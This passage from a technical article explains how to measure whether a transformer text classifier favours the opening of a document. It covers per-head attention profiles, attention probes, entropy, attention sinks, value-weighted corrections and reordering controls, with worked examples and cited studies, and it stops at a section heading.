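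After setting these tokens aside, the developer should average over heads before rescaling. A head that gives 98% of its weight to special tokens and 2% to the article then contributes little to the profile, as it should. Rescaling each head separately would enlarge that 2% to 100%, and the head would count as much as one that attends only to the text. The post on GPT-2 also drops about the first five positions, because heads in later layers often put most of their weight on the start of the input when they have little to contribute. If a classifier is suspected of relying on its first words, dropping those positions could remove the effect being tested, so the developer should plot the profile both with and without them.

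### Attention weights or logits

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* argues for plotting logits because they measure the affinity between two tokens without the effect of the softmax. A start token with a very high logit shrinks the weights of all other tokens but leaves their logits unchanged. Longer texts also lower the weights but not the logits.

Only the differences between logits within a row matter, because adding 3 to every logit in a row leaves its weights the same, as the post on GPT-2 points out. A developer who averages logits over heads should therefore subtract the mean of each row first.

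Average logits can also hide a few tokens that dominate the output. If one token in a block of ten has a logit of 5 and the others have 0, the average logit is only 0.5, but softmax over the block would give that token 94% of the weight. Weights are the better default for a profile because the head uses them to form its output. Logits help when a developer wants to know whether later tokens lost weight because their own logits fell or only because another token had a high logit.

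### Why each head needs its own plot

Consider a layer with four heads and an article cut into five equal blocks, with the special tokens already removed:

| Head | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
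| Average | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The uniform share is 0.20, so the profile is 1.75, 0.75, 0.625, 0.625 and 1.25. On average, the layer attends most to the first block and gives the last block slightly more than the uniform share, but no single head has this pattern. Head C gives the last block three times its uniform share and the first block only half. If the label depends mostly on what C copies, the classifier could favour endings even though its average profile peaks at the start.

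Even within one layer, heads differ in how their attention varies with position. According to the post on positional kernels, three of the twelve heads in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 are local, with attention that falls off sharply with distance, seven decay slowly and two are close to uniform. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found that some heads in language models always concentrated their attention on almost a single token, while the spread of others depended on the context. A head of the second kind may have a flat average profile because it attends to the opening of some articles and the end of others.

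With 144 heads, a practical way to show the profile is a heatmap with one row per head and one column per block. Sorting the rows by the share of attention on the first block makes groups of similar heads easy to find. A separate heatmap for each label is also useful, since a classifier could rely on openings for sport but not for business.

### How much the profile varies

A profile should have error bars computed across articles, because tokens within an article are not independent. Suppose the first block has an average ratio of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.8 between articles. With 500 articles, the standard error is about 0.04. If only 20 articles are long enough to contain the last block, its standard error is about 0.18 with the same standard deviation, so a small rise at the end of the profile could be due to chance.

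Error bars computed across articles measure variation for only one trained classifier. Training the same network again from a different random seed could give a different profile with the same accuracy, in which case the profile is weak evidence of what networks learn from the training data. Comparing several runs can check for this, but the comparison has to use averages or groups of heads, because head 7 in one run has no particular relation to head 7 in another. Maiorca and colleagues note the same problem when comparing different models.

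### Attention probes

Attention probes avoid many of these complications. A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states (internal vectors) of a language model whose weights stay fixed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, at a tiny fraction of the cost of having a second language model check each request.

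The version that the research group EleutherAI published has one learned query $q_h$ per head instead of a query for every position. It therefore produces one attention weight per token and head, with no grid and no choice of row. For hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the score for a label is

$$s = \sum_h \sum_{j} \alpha_{hj}\,(v_h \cdot x_j), \qquad \alpha_{hj} = \frac{\exp(q_h \cdot x_j + m_h\, j)}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_h \cdot x_l + m_h\, l)},$$

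where $v_h$ is a learned vector for that label and $m_h$ is a learned position slope. Kramár and colleagues omit the slope and pass each hidden state through a small feed-forward network first, but their score is also a sum over heads and tokens.

Because the score is an exact sum, a developer can list how much each token's hidden state adds to it. These contributions are more informative than the weights. Suppose one head gives token 1 a weight of 0.7 and token 2 a weight of 0.3, and that $v_h \cdot x_j$ is 0.1 for token 1 and 2 for token 2. Their contributions are 0.07 and 0.6, so most of the score comes from the token with less attention. Adding up contributions by block gives a profile of the score, but this profile does not predict what deleting a token would do. Without token 2, token 1 would have a weight of 1, so the score would be 0.1, not the 0.07 left after subtracting token 2's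 contribution.

The position slope is a learned version of the distance penalty that Press and colleagues fixed in advance, and a developer can read it off without running any documents. With a slope of −0.01 per token and otherwise equal logits, the weight on token $j$ is proportional to $e^{-0.01j}$. In a 400-token text, the first 100 tokens then receive

$$\frac{1-e^{-1}}{1-e^{-4}} \approx 0.64$$

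of the weight instead of 0.25, and the last 100 receive 3%. EleutherAI's code allows counting from either end, so the sign is meaningful only together with the direction of the count.

A slope's effect depends strongly on text length. At a slope of −0.01, the first quarter of a 40-token text gets 29% of the weight, barely above the 25% it would get under uniform attention. The first quarter of a 4,000-token text gets more than 99.9%. A probe trained on short texts could therefore learn a slope that does no harm on them but gives almost no weight to anything after the opening of a long text.

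Attention can still depend on position when the slope is zero. According to the post on GPT-2, later layers develop their own representations of position, such as the number of the current sentence. If the hidden states contain this information, the query $q_h$ can give early tokens more weight regardless of the slope. The developer should therefore also average the actual weights $\alpha_{hj}$ over documents, using the same blocks and baseline as for a transformer.

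Long texts also cause problems for probes without a slope. If one token has a logit of 5 and all others have 0, it gets 60% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens but only 1.5% in a text of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes trained on short prompts produced too many false alarms on long ones. They replaced the weighted average with the highest-scoring token for each head, partly to keep long texts from diluting a short harmful passage.

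Retraining a probe takes little compute, so repeating it from different random starting points can show how much of the probe's profile is due to chance. Kramár and colleagues saw high variance between starting points, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores of three seeds. The weights before training also provide a baseline. *ReLope* (2026), which uses a probe to predict whether a model will answer correctly, starts the query near zero, so the weights are almost uniform before training. EleutherAI starts the query at exactly zero. If the slope also starts at zero, any tilt in the final weights comes from training.

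### Entropy relative to uniform attention

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights. For weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, the entropy relative to uniform attention is

$$\tilde{H} = \frac{-\sum_{j}\alpha_j \log \alpha_j}{\log n}.$$

The attention entropy divided by $\log n$ is 1 for uniform attention and 0 when one token gets all the attention. The division is necessary because longer texts allow higher entropy. An entropy of 3.9 is the maximum for 50 tokens but only 65% of the maximum for 400. If the developer counts special tokens among the positions that receive attention, as *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) does for models of protein sequences, $n$ has to include them.

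EleutherAI made this comparison for every text and head in its test sets and averaged the results. The relative entropy varied widely between datasets but generally rose as the number of heads went from one to two to eight. Attention therefore tended to be more diffuse with more heads, which makes the weights harder to interpret. Accuracy also tended to improve with more heads, as the eight-head probes were mostly more accurate than probes that average all tokens, while single-head probes had mixed results.

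*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables, explains that averaging the weights before computing the entropy exaggerates the spread, because weights concentrated in different places average to a flatter profile. In the four-head example, the relative entropies of A, B, C and D are 0.76, 1, 0.76 and 0.84, with a mean of 0.84, while the relative entropy of their average profile is 0.94.

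Entropy also detects positional preferences poorly. Heads A and C have the same entropy although they favour opposite ends of the text. On a 400-token text, the probe with a slope of −0.01 has a relative entropy of 0.92, which looks almost uniform even though 64% of its weight falls on the first quarter. A developer can use entropy to identify selective heads, but needs the profile to see where they attend.

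### What a weight on a token refers to

The most heavily weighted words can suggest what a probe relies on. EleutherAI examined these words for its single-head probes and found that the one trained on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, attended to gender-related words. The dataset labels each biography with an occupation and a gender. A probe that predicts gender should use such words, but they would be a shortcut for one that predicts occupation, and the heatmap could look the same in both cases.

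Even an exact sum over tokens is a sum over hidden states, and each hidden state already contains information from other tokens. EleutherAI took its hidden states from layer 5 or deeper in two Gemma models, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the information from preceding tokens as compressed and filtered. A high weight on token 300 of the bankruptcy article could therefore reflect the word at that position, the court ruling just before it, or the football score in the first line.

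In a left-to-right model, this ambiguity affects the end of the text more than the beginning. The hidden state at token 10 can contain information only from the first ten tokens, so a large contribution from that position must reflect the opening. The last token's hidden state can contain information from anywhere in the article, so a probe can rely heavily on the opening while its profile peaks at the end. In a BERT-style model, where information moves in both directions, even the first token's contribution may reflect the last paragraph.

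## Ruling out attention sinks and informative openings

After the developer has corrected for attention windows, padding and article length, the profile of the newspaper's classifier may still peak in the first block. The peak could come from attention sinks, or from informative opening sentences that the heads would attend to anywhere in the article. The developer has to check for both, because correcting for sinks doesn't correct for informative openings.

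### Why attention sinks form

With softmax, a head cannot give every token a weight of zero. If a head picks out words about courts and an article contains none, equal logits would make it spread its weight evenly and output the average of the article's value vectors, which is noise with respect to courts. Training can remove this noise by giving one token, the sink, a high logit and a value vector close to zero. In a 400-token article where the sink has a logit of 10 and the other tokens have 0, the sink receives 98% of the weight, and the head adds almost nothing to the pooling token. The head still works on articles that mention courts, because the word "court" with a logit of 14 would receive 98% of the weight instead.

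The value vector has to be small for this to work. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound for a head that gives a sink $s$ at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight and whose output has a length of at most $\delta$:

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. If the sink gets 90% of the weight, the output is no longer than 0.05 and the longest value vector has length 1, the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.17.

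*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) directly tests the role of softmax in a model with one layer and one head. The task requires a response only at a trigger token. At every other token, the trained softmax model put nearly all its attention weight on the first position. A second model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, reached similar accuracy with almost no weight on the first position.

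Softmax alone doesn't produce a sink, though. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) trained models of about a million parameters and removed almost all of the sink by changing only the training objective (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). The two results are compatible if a sink forms only when the task often requires a head to contribute nothing. Fine-tuning changes the task, so the developer should measure sinks in the fine-tuned classifier rather than rely on figures for its base model.

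### How much attention sinks receive

Rizwan and colleagues also repeat a widely quoted figure, that a language model gave an average of 46.7% of its attention across layers to the first token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported this figure in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, after measuring it in a baseline model with 15 billion parameters. The share in layer 21 was 83%.

Qiu and colleagues then trained a version with a gate on each head's output that can scale it down to nearly zero. The first token's share of attention fell to 4.8%, and the model predicted text slightly better. This fits the explanation above, because a head with a gate doesn't need a sink to contribute nothing. When all heads had to share the same gate values, the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. Rizwan and colleagues did not find the published effect of gating in their much smaller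 models.

The 46.7% figure comes from one left-to-right language model, and BERT-style classifiers behave differently. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that BERT's deeper layers consistently give much of their attention to [CLS] and to [SEP], the token that marks the end of a text segment. *What are you sinking?* (2025) measured a sink concentration of 32% in the first layer of BERT and 28% in the first layer of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative, compared with 80–90% in typical left-to-right models. It also found that both encoders had reference points at the beginning and end of the text.

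In a BERT classifier, dropping the special tokens should remove much of the sink from the profile. Some left-to-right models have no start token, so the first word of the article can become the sink. Dropping special tokens then leaves the sink in the first block.

### What makes the first position special

In left-to-right models, the first token can attend only to itself, so each head copies its value vector unmixed, while every later token receives an average. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, estimate how much averaging shortens the result. If the value vectors have length 1 and an average dot product of $\rho$ with each other, the expected squared length of a head's output is

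$$\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_j \alpha_j^2 .$$

The sum is 1 for the first token, so the output has length 1. The sum is 1/64 for a token that attends evenly to 64 positions, which gives a length of about 0.51 when $\rho = 0.25$. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at position 64.

The feed-forward networks that follow can detect and amplify this difference. Peng and colleagues found that, after two layers, the vector at the first position had become very long and had nearly the same direction whatever the text. Heads in all later layers can then learn one key direction that reliably identifies the sink.

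To find out whether the start token itself matters, Peng and colleagues removed it and measured the share of heads that still gave the first position more than 30% of their attention, a measure from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). In Llama-3.1-8B the share fell only from 94% to 89%, and from the third layer onwards it stayed at 95%. In Mistral-7B it fell from 87% to 2%. They attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding attention window, which prevented later tokens in long training texts from attending to the first position, so the model learned to use the start token itself as the sink.

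GPT-2 forms attention sinks through yet another mechanism. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran the model on 300 texts of 40 tokens each. In eight of its twelve layers, tokens in the second half of the text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Erasing the first token's word vector left the share at 56%, but replacing the first position vector with the second cut it to 2%. The first feed-forward network turns the first position vector into a signal that matches a constant part of the queries in later layers. Other architectures form sinks without one or another of these components, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism produces all sinks.

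Peng's explanation cannot apply to BERT, which has no causal mask. The GPT-2 mechanism might apply, because BERT also learns a vector for each position, but Ran-Milo and colleagues tested only GPT-2. A developer can test whether the sink depends on the position or the token by putting a neutral token in front of the articles and computing the profile again. The peak will stay at the first position if the sink depends on position, and will move with the old first token if it depends on that token.

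In a left-to-right classifier, the mask also limits what a sink at the first position can transmit. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that a start token's vector contains nothing about the article. It therefore can't pass any of the article's content to the label, however much attention the last token gives it. If the sink is the first word, it can pass on only that word. When Zhu and colleagues changed the mask in one layer so that the start token could attend to the whole prompt, the sink weakened and attention moved towards tokens with content.

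### Weighting attention by the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction for sinks that takes the value vectors into account. Instead of the weight alone, they measure the length of the vector that position $j$ adds to the head's output:

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O .$$

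Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector multiplied by the output matrix $W_O$, which converts it into the form that the head adds to the pooling token's vector. A large weight on a zero vector now counts as zero.

They applied this to BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops received large attention weights but generally contributed little to the output. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the vector was −0.69, so heads that attended to it more tended to copy less from it. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

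The correction can reverse the conclusion drawn from a profile. In the four-head example from the previous section, head A gave block 1 a weight of 0.60. Suppose head A's value vectors in block 1 have length 0.05, and all others in the layer have length 1. Head A's contribution from block 1 is then 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. The contributions of the four heads add up to 0.83 for block 1, 1.00 for block 5 and 3.43 across all blocks.

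| Share of the layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 35% | 15% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Weighted by vector length | 24% | 17% | 15% | 15% | 29% |

The layer favours the opening when measured by attention weights, but favours the ending after the correction. The first block still gets more than the even share of 20% because head D also attends to it.

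The correction can itself introduce a content effect. Kobayashi and colleagues found that frequent words have shorter vectors in BERT, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the length of its vector. News openings contain many names, so the openings' share could rise for reasons unrelated to position. The sum over heads also ignores cancellation, since two heads that add opposite vectors have no joint effect on the output. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore also describe a version that adds the heads' vectors before measuring the length.

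More recent measurements support the idea that many sinks are nearly inert. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied models that process images and text together. In the families whose layers all have full attention, sinks took 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the length of the output vector. Removing their contribution hardly changed the vector's direction. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off single heads in three language models and found that the heads with the strongest sinks mattered least for accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The second result is weaker evidence, because other heads may compensate for the missing one.

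### When sinks affect the output

A short value vector can still have a large effect if it points in the opposite direction to the others. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink whose value is −0.1 along some direction, and 0.1 to a word whose value is 1. The output along that direction is −0.09 + 0.10 = 0.01. Without the sink's contribution it would be 0.10, ten times as large.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found this kind of opposition in Llama-3.1-8B. The first token's value vector had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the other tokens' value vectors, which averaged about +0.2 with each other. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) also reports slightly negative similarities. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, the model's predictions became steadily worse.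 They suggest that the sink cancels noise that builds up from many small weights.

To capture this, they multiply the weight by the direction of the vector as well as its length:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j),$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the output matrix and $o_i$ is the output. These contributions sum to 1 and can be negative. Among tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contributions, weights and lengths together explained 58%, and weights and directions together explained 83%. For the first token, attention weights explained only 8%.

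In tests on four language models, Cunningham and Muça Cirone erased the value vectors of the non-sink tokens that each measure ranked highest. Erasing the tokens chosen by contribution weights did the most damage, followed by those chosen by length-weighted attention and then by raw attention. But contribution weights are unstable when a head's output is close to zero. In the example above, the sink's contribution is −9 and the word's is +10. A few such heads could dominate an average over documents, so dividing by the output of the whole layer, a version Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define, is safer.

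Some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found that removing the image sinks' contribution in Google's Gemma-4 greatly changed the direction of the output, which had a cosine similarity of 0.02 to 0.67 with the original. The attention pattern looked the same as in models where the sinks were inert.

Fesser and colleagues found both cases in a single image model. In the early and middle layers, most sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, and setting them to zero made little difference. In deeper layers, some sinks had value vectors of normal length and added roughly the same vector to every position. Setting those value vectors to zero changed the model's final vectors substantially, but replacing them with the sink's value vectors from another image changed the final vectors much less. The vector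 these "broadcast" sinks added was therefore mostly the same for all images.

Sinks of this type in a text classifier would shift the scores of all articles by a similar amount, so they could not by themselves explain why one article's label depends on the content of its opening.

To learn what a sink contributes, the developer should set its value vector to zero, keep all the attention weights as they were, and compare the class probabilities. Moving attention away from the sink would also change how much the other tokens contribute. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) altered the keys of sink tokens so that attention moved elsewhere, and accuracy fell on two tests with audio and video. It concludes that the keys carry useful information, but noise from the tokens that received the attention could also have caused the drop. Fesser and colleagues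 likewise found that blocking attention to a near-zero sink disrupted the model far more than erasing its value vector.

A sink is also weak evidence about whether a model prefers content in some positions. In the small models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, attention on the first token and the effect of position on recall varied independently.

### Putting every segment in every position

Even if the peak survives the correction for value vectors, it may only reflect what the openings contain. The reordered documents described in the previous section, in which every segment appears equally often in each place, allow the developer to calculate how much of the peak comes from position. Suppose three segments receive these average shares of attention:

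| Segment | First place | Second place | Third place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.483 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.233 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.283 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.333 |

The share $a_{sk}$ of segment $s$ in place $k$ then splits into four parts:

$$a_{sk} = \mu + p_k + c_s + r_{sk}.$$

The baseline $\mu$ is the overall average. The position effect $p_k$ is the average for position $k$ minus the baseline, the content effect $c_s$ is the average for segment $s$ minus the baseline, and $r_{sk}$ is the remainder. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits a transformer's internal vectors in the same way.

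For segment A in first place, the baseline is 0.333, the position effect is 0.45 − 0.333 = 0.117, and the content effect is 0.483 − 0.333 = 0.150. These add up to 0.60, which is all the attention A receives there. If the original document had the order A, B, C, its profile would have been 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6 times the even share. With the content balanced across positions, the profile is 1.35, 0.9 and 0.75. More than half of the opening's excess attention came from the content of segment A, but the classifier also gives any segment more attention when it comes first.

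In this example the remainder is zero for all nine cells. Real measurements will have nonzero remainders, for instance when a segment draws extra attention only in first position, where it reads like a headline. If the remainders are as large as the position effects, the effect of position can't be summarized in a single number, and the developer should show the whole table.

The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 for three segments to 120 for five. Five rotations put each of five segments in each position once, but they mostly keep the same neighbours together, so a random sample of orders is better if the classifier is fast. The segments should also have similar lengths, because swapping a long one with a short one shifts all the text between them. If the segments come from a single article, reordering can also break references. For example, "the club" may now appear before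 the paragraph that introduces the club, and the classifier was not trained on such articles.

Reordering the text cannot distinguish an attention sink from a positional shortcut. If the first position receives 30% of the attention whatever word is there, the calculation counts all of it as a position effect. The developer should therefore fill in the table twice, once with the attention weights and once with those weights multiplied by the lengths of the value vectors. A position effect that appears only with the unmultiplied weights probably comes from a sink.

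### Comparing the classifier with its starting point

Running the same documents through the pretrained model, before fine-tuning, shows how much of the peak was already there. If the position effect for first place is 0.100 in that model and 0.117 in the classifier, training on the newspaper's labels added only 0.017, and most of the effect comes from pretraining or the network's design.

The comparison shows where the tilt came from, but an inherited tilt can do as much harm as a new one. Coelho and colleagues found a preference for early text in a search model before it was trained on any search queries. A large change also doesn't prove that fine-tuning created a shortcut. If the openings contain the evidence, a classifier that learns to find evidence will attend to them more. The comparison is therefore more informative on reordered documents than on ordinary articles.

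Some of the change in the pooling token's attention will reflect its new use as a summary of the document. Before fine-tuning, its final vector served another purpose, such as predicting the next word in a left-to-right model. Fine-tuning could also change the value vectors while leaving the attention weights almost unchanged, so the developer should compare the length-weighted profiles too.

### A fixed dummy segment

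Reordering every article takes many runs. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, instead moved a fixed dummy document through the input and used the attention it received in each place as a baseline. Their setting was a language model that answers a question from a list of retrieved documents. They assumed that the attention on document $x$ in place $k$ is a sum:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x, k) = \mathrm{rel}(x) + \mathrm{bias}(k) + \epsilon,$$

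where $\mathrm{rel}(x)$ is the document's relevance to the question, $\mathrm{bias}(k)$ is the effect of its place and $\epsilon$ is noise. The dummy has the same relevance everywhere, so subtracting its attention in place $k$ removes the bias and leaves the document's relevance plus a constant.

If segment B is the dummy in the three-segment example, subtracting its row from A's gives 0.25 in all three positions, and subtracting it from C's gives 0.05. The adjusted attention no longer depends on position, and A still ranks above C.

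Hsieh and colleagues checked the assumption on 100 questions, each with 20 documents, using the language model Vicuna-7B. If one document received more attention in place $k$ than in place $l$, a second document did too in 83% of cases. If one document received more attention than another in one place, it also did in a different place 72% of the time. Chance would give about 50% for each, so the assumption holds as a tendency but fails for many pairs. The difference in attention between two documents in one place had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their difference in another. A model in which the effects multiply instead of adding did about equally well, at 0.75.

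The subtraction was still useful. When the document with the answer was in the middle of 20, ranking by raw attention put it in the top three 21% of the time, compared with 68% for adjusted attention. Hsieh and colleagues then rescaled the model's attention to match the adjusted values, and its answers improved by 6 to 15 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle.

For the newspaper, the dummy could be a paragraph of neutral text as long as a block, inserted at each block boundary in turn. An article with seven blocks then needs eight runs. The result depends on the dummy, because a paragraph that looks out of place in a news story may attract attention for that reason, and more so at the top than in the middle. Comparing the curves from several dummies would reveal this. A neutral paragraph also cannot show whether position matters more for text with strong evidence.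 The percentages for Vicuna may not carry over, because a classifier has no question to compare documents with.

Hsieh and colleagues also note that a preference for the beginning or end may suit some tasks, so removing it could do harm.

### The positional part of the logits

For models with learned position vectors, the developer can also estimate the effect of position from the logits. Suppose the key at position $j$ is the sum of a content part $E_j$ and a positional part $P_j$. Because the softmax takes exponentials, the two parts multiply:

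$$\alpha_j = \frac{\kappa_j\, g_j}{\sum_l \kappa_l\, g_l}, \qquad \kappa_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot P_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q \cdot P_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad g_j = \exp(q \cdot E_j/\sqrt{d_k}).$$

The curve $\kappa$, the head's positional kernel for the query $q$, gives the attention weights that the head would have if the content were the same everywhere. For example, if the kernel is 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 at three positions, and the content factor $g$ is 3 for the third word and 1 for the others, the weights are about 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. The head attends most to the third position, even though the kernel is largest at the first.

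The developer can estimate the positional part by averaging the keys at each position, as in the GPT-2 example in the previous section. The averages also contain the typical content of a key, which cancels in the softmax if it is the same at every position. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) similarly uses averages to split the queries, keys and values of large language models into positional and semantic parts.

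Ordinary news articles don't meet the condition about typical content, because their openings contain more names and their endings more background. The average key at position 20 therefore reflects names as well as position. The kernel would then mix the effect of informative openings into the effect of position, which the control is meant to prevent. The developer should instead average the keys over texts with shuffled segments.

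The split is also most reliable in the first layer, where each input is the sum of a word vector and a position vector, rescaled by an amount that depends on both. The kernel is only a rough guide in later layers, which develop their own representations of position. With rotary encoding, the effect of position depends on the content of the key as well as on the query, so a separate kernel is only an approximation.

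A kernel also includes attention sinks. In GPT-2, the sink comes from the first position vector, so kernels can peak at the first position even in heads that copy almost nothing from it. Multiplying the kernel at each position by the average norm of the value vectors there reduces the sink to roughly what it contributes, while keeping the first words in the curve.

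## What attention profiles have shown in trained models

Correcting a profile for attention sinks and informative openings makes it a better measure of attention, but doesn't show whether attention predicts what a model does. A few research groups have studied both attention and model behavior, most of them in encoders for search rather than classifiers.

### A news classifier with a favoured first token

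In the oldest case, which is also the closest to the newspaper's, Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues (*AttViz*, 2020) fine-tuned BERT on 60% of a collection of 2,225 BBC articles in five topics, such as business and sport. The classifier sorted whole articles with 96% accuracy. They then ran short segments through it and displayed the attention in an online tool, either for each head or as the mean, maximum or minimum across heads. In most of the documents they inspected, the first token stood out.

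They suggested that pretraining may have left BERT with a tendency to emphasise the first token, or that the first word of a news segment may be a good clue to its topic. They did not test how moving or removing the first word affected the predicted label, so they could not tell which explanation was right. An attention sink could be a third explanation.

Their argument that the habit is learned in pretraining is weak. They suggest that learning to predict the next token makes the first one important, but BERT learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Yu and colleagues found only a slight positional bias in BERT before fine-tuning. When they compared each document's vector with the vectors of its ten equal parts, the similarity varied by just 0.042 and was a little higher at the ends than in the middle. In ModernBERT-base, training on evidence at the beginning raised this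 range from 0.032 to 0.259. These figures describe document vectors, though, and a habit in the attention might not appear in them.

AttViz also displays an unusual part of the attention grid, the weight $\alpha_{ii}$ that each token gives itself. This weight measures how much of its own content a token keeps, not how much [CLS] copies from it. So a first token with high attention to itself could have little influence on the predicted topic.

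### Question answering with a known skew

When training data have a known positional skew, researchers can check whether it shows up in the model's attention weights. *On Answer Position Bias in Transformers for Question Answering* (Glater and Santos, 2023) does this for five question-answering models with different architectures and position encodings. Ko and colleagues had earlier traced the same kind of bias through hidden vectors.

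Glater and Santos found that the models tended to reproduce the skew in their attention matrices. The resulting vectors tied the answer to its usual position, and the models did badly when the answer was somewhere else. A strong positional shortcut can thus be visible in attention, but a similar pattern in another model doesn't prove that it uses a shortcut, because the pattern may have other causes.

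### Search vectors for joined articles

*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* gives a more detailed comparison for mGTE, a multilingual search encoder whose pooling token is at the front, as in BERT. The researchers used the reordered documents described earlier, each made of three to six Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, in six languages. To get the profile, they averaged the pooling token's attention over the last six layers in blocks of 128 tokens.

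The behavioural check used the cosine similarity between the vector of the whole document and the vector of each article on its own. Without a positional preference, the average similarity would be the same at every position. In German documents with three articles, it was 0.94 for the first article and 0.43 for each of the other two. In English documents with three articles, it was 0.75 for the first, 0.70 for the second and 0.64 for the third.

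The attention profile peaked in the first block of text, which agrees with the direction of this bias. Some finer details also matched, as with five Hindi articles, where attention rose slightly again in the middle and towards the end, and the similarities were 0.68, 0.46, 0.52, 0.59 and 0.58.

The researchers nonetheless describe the agreement as partial. For example, with three articles, attention was front-loaded in both English and Hindi, but moving an article from first to second place lowered its similarity by 0.05 in English and 0.49 in Hindi. A developer would not have guessed this tenfold difference from seeing only that both profiles leaned towards the front.

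A second encoder, jina-v3, averages the final vectors of all tokens instead of using a pooling token, so every position has the same weight at the end. Its bias in English was larger than mGTE's, with similarities of 0.79, 0.51 and 0.46. To find the source, the researchers averaged each article's token vectors inside the joined document and compared the result with the article's standalone vector. The similarity was 0.92 for the first article, 0.67 for the second and 0.72 for the third. The neighbouring articles had changed the later articles' token vectors more than the first one's, before pooling. A classifier that averages its final vectors could have the same problem, even though a profile of its pooling step would be flat.

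### Evening out the attention

The researchers went beyond comparing curves and changed mGTE's attention while the model was running. In every head of the last six layers, they gave each of the $n$ blocks the same total weight:

$$\alpha'_k = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_{j \in b(k)} \alpha_j},$$

where $b(k)$ is the block that contains token $k$. The pooling token has a block of its own. Suppose it gives itself 0.40 of its attention and gives three blocks of text 0.36, 0.15 and 0.09. After the change, all four receive 0.25. Tokens within a block keep their relative weights, so a word that had a third of its block's attention still has a third. The method requires no retraining.

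These are the similarities for documents with three articles in one language:

| Language | Attention | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Original | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| English | Evened out | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| German | Original | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| German | Evened out | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Hindi | Original | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Hindi | Evened out | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

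The gap between the first two German articles shrank from 0.51 to 0.08, and the small gap in English closed. The first German article's score fell, but the average over the three German positions rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62. This is better evidence than two curves of similar shape, because the researchers changed only the attention weights and the bias fell. At least part of mGTE's preference for early text therefore depends on the pooling token's attention.

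Evening out the attention didn't always make the similarities equal. When a German article came before two English ones, the similarities were 0.72, 0.69 and 0.66 before the change and 0.62, 0.73 and 0.71 after it, so the English articles now scored higher. The researchers conclude that mGTE favours English, and that the advantage of coming first had hidden this.

### What the correction costs in search

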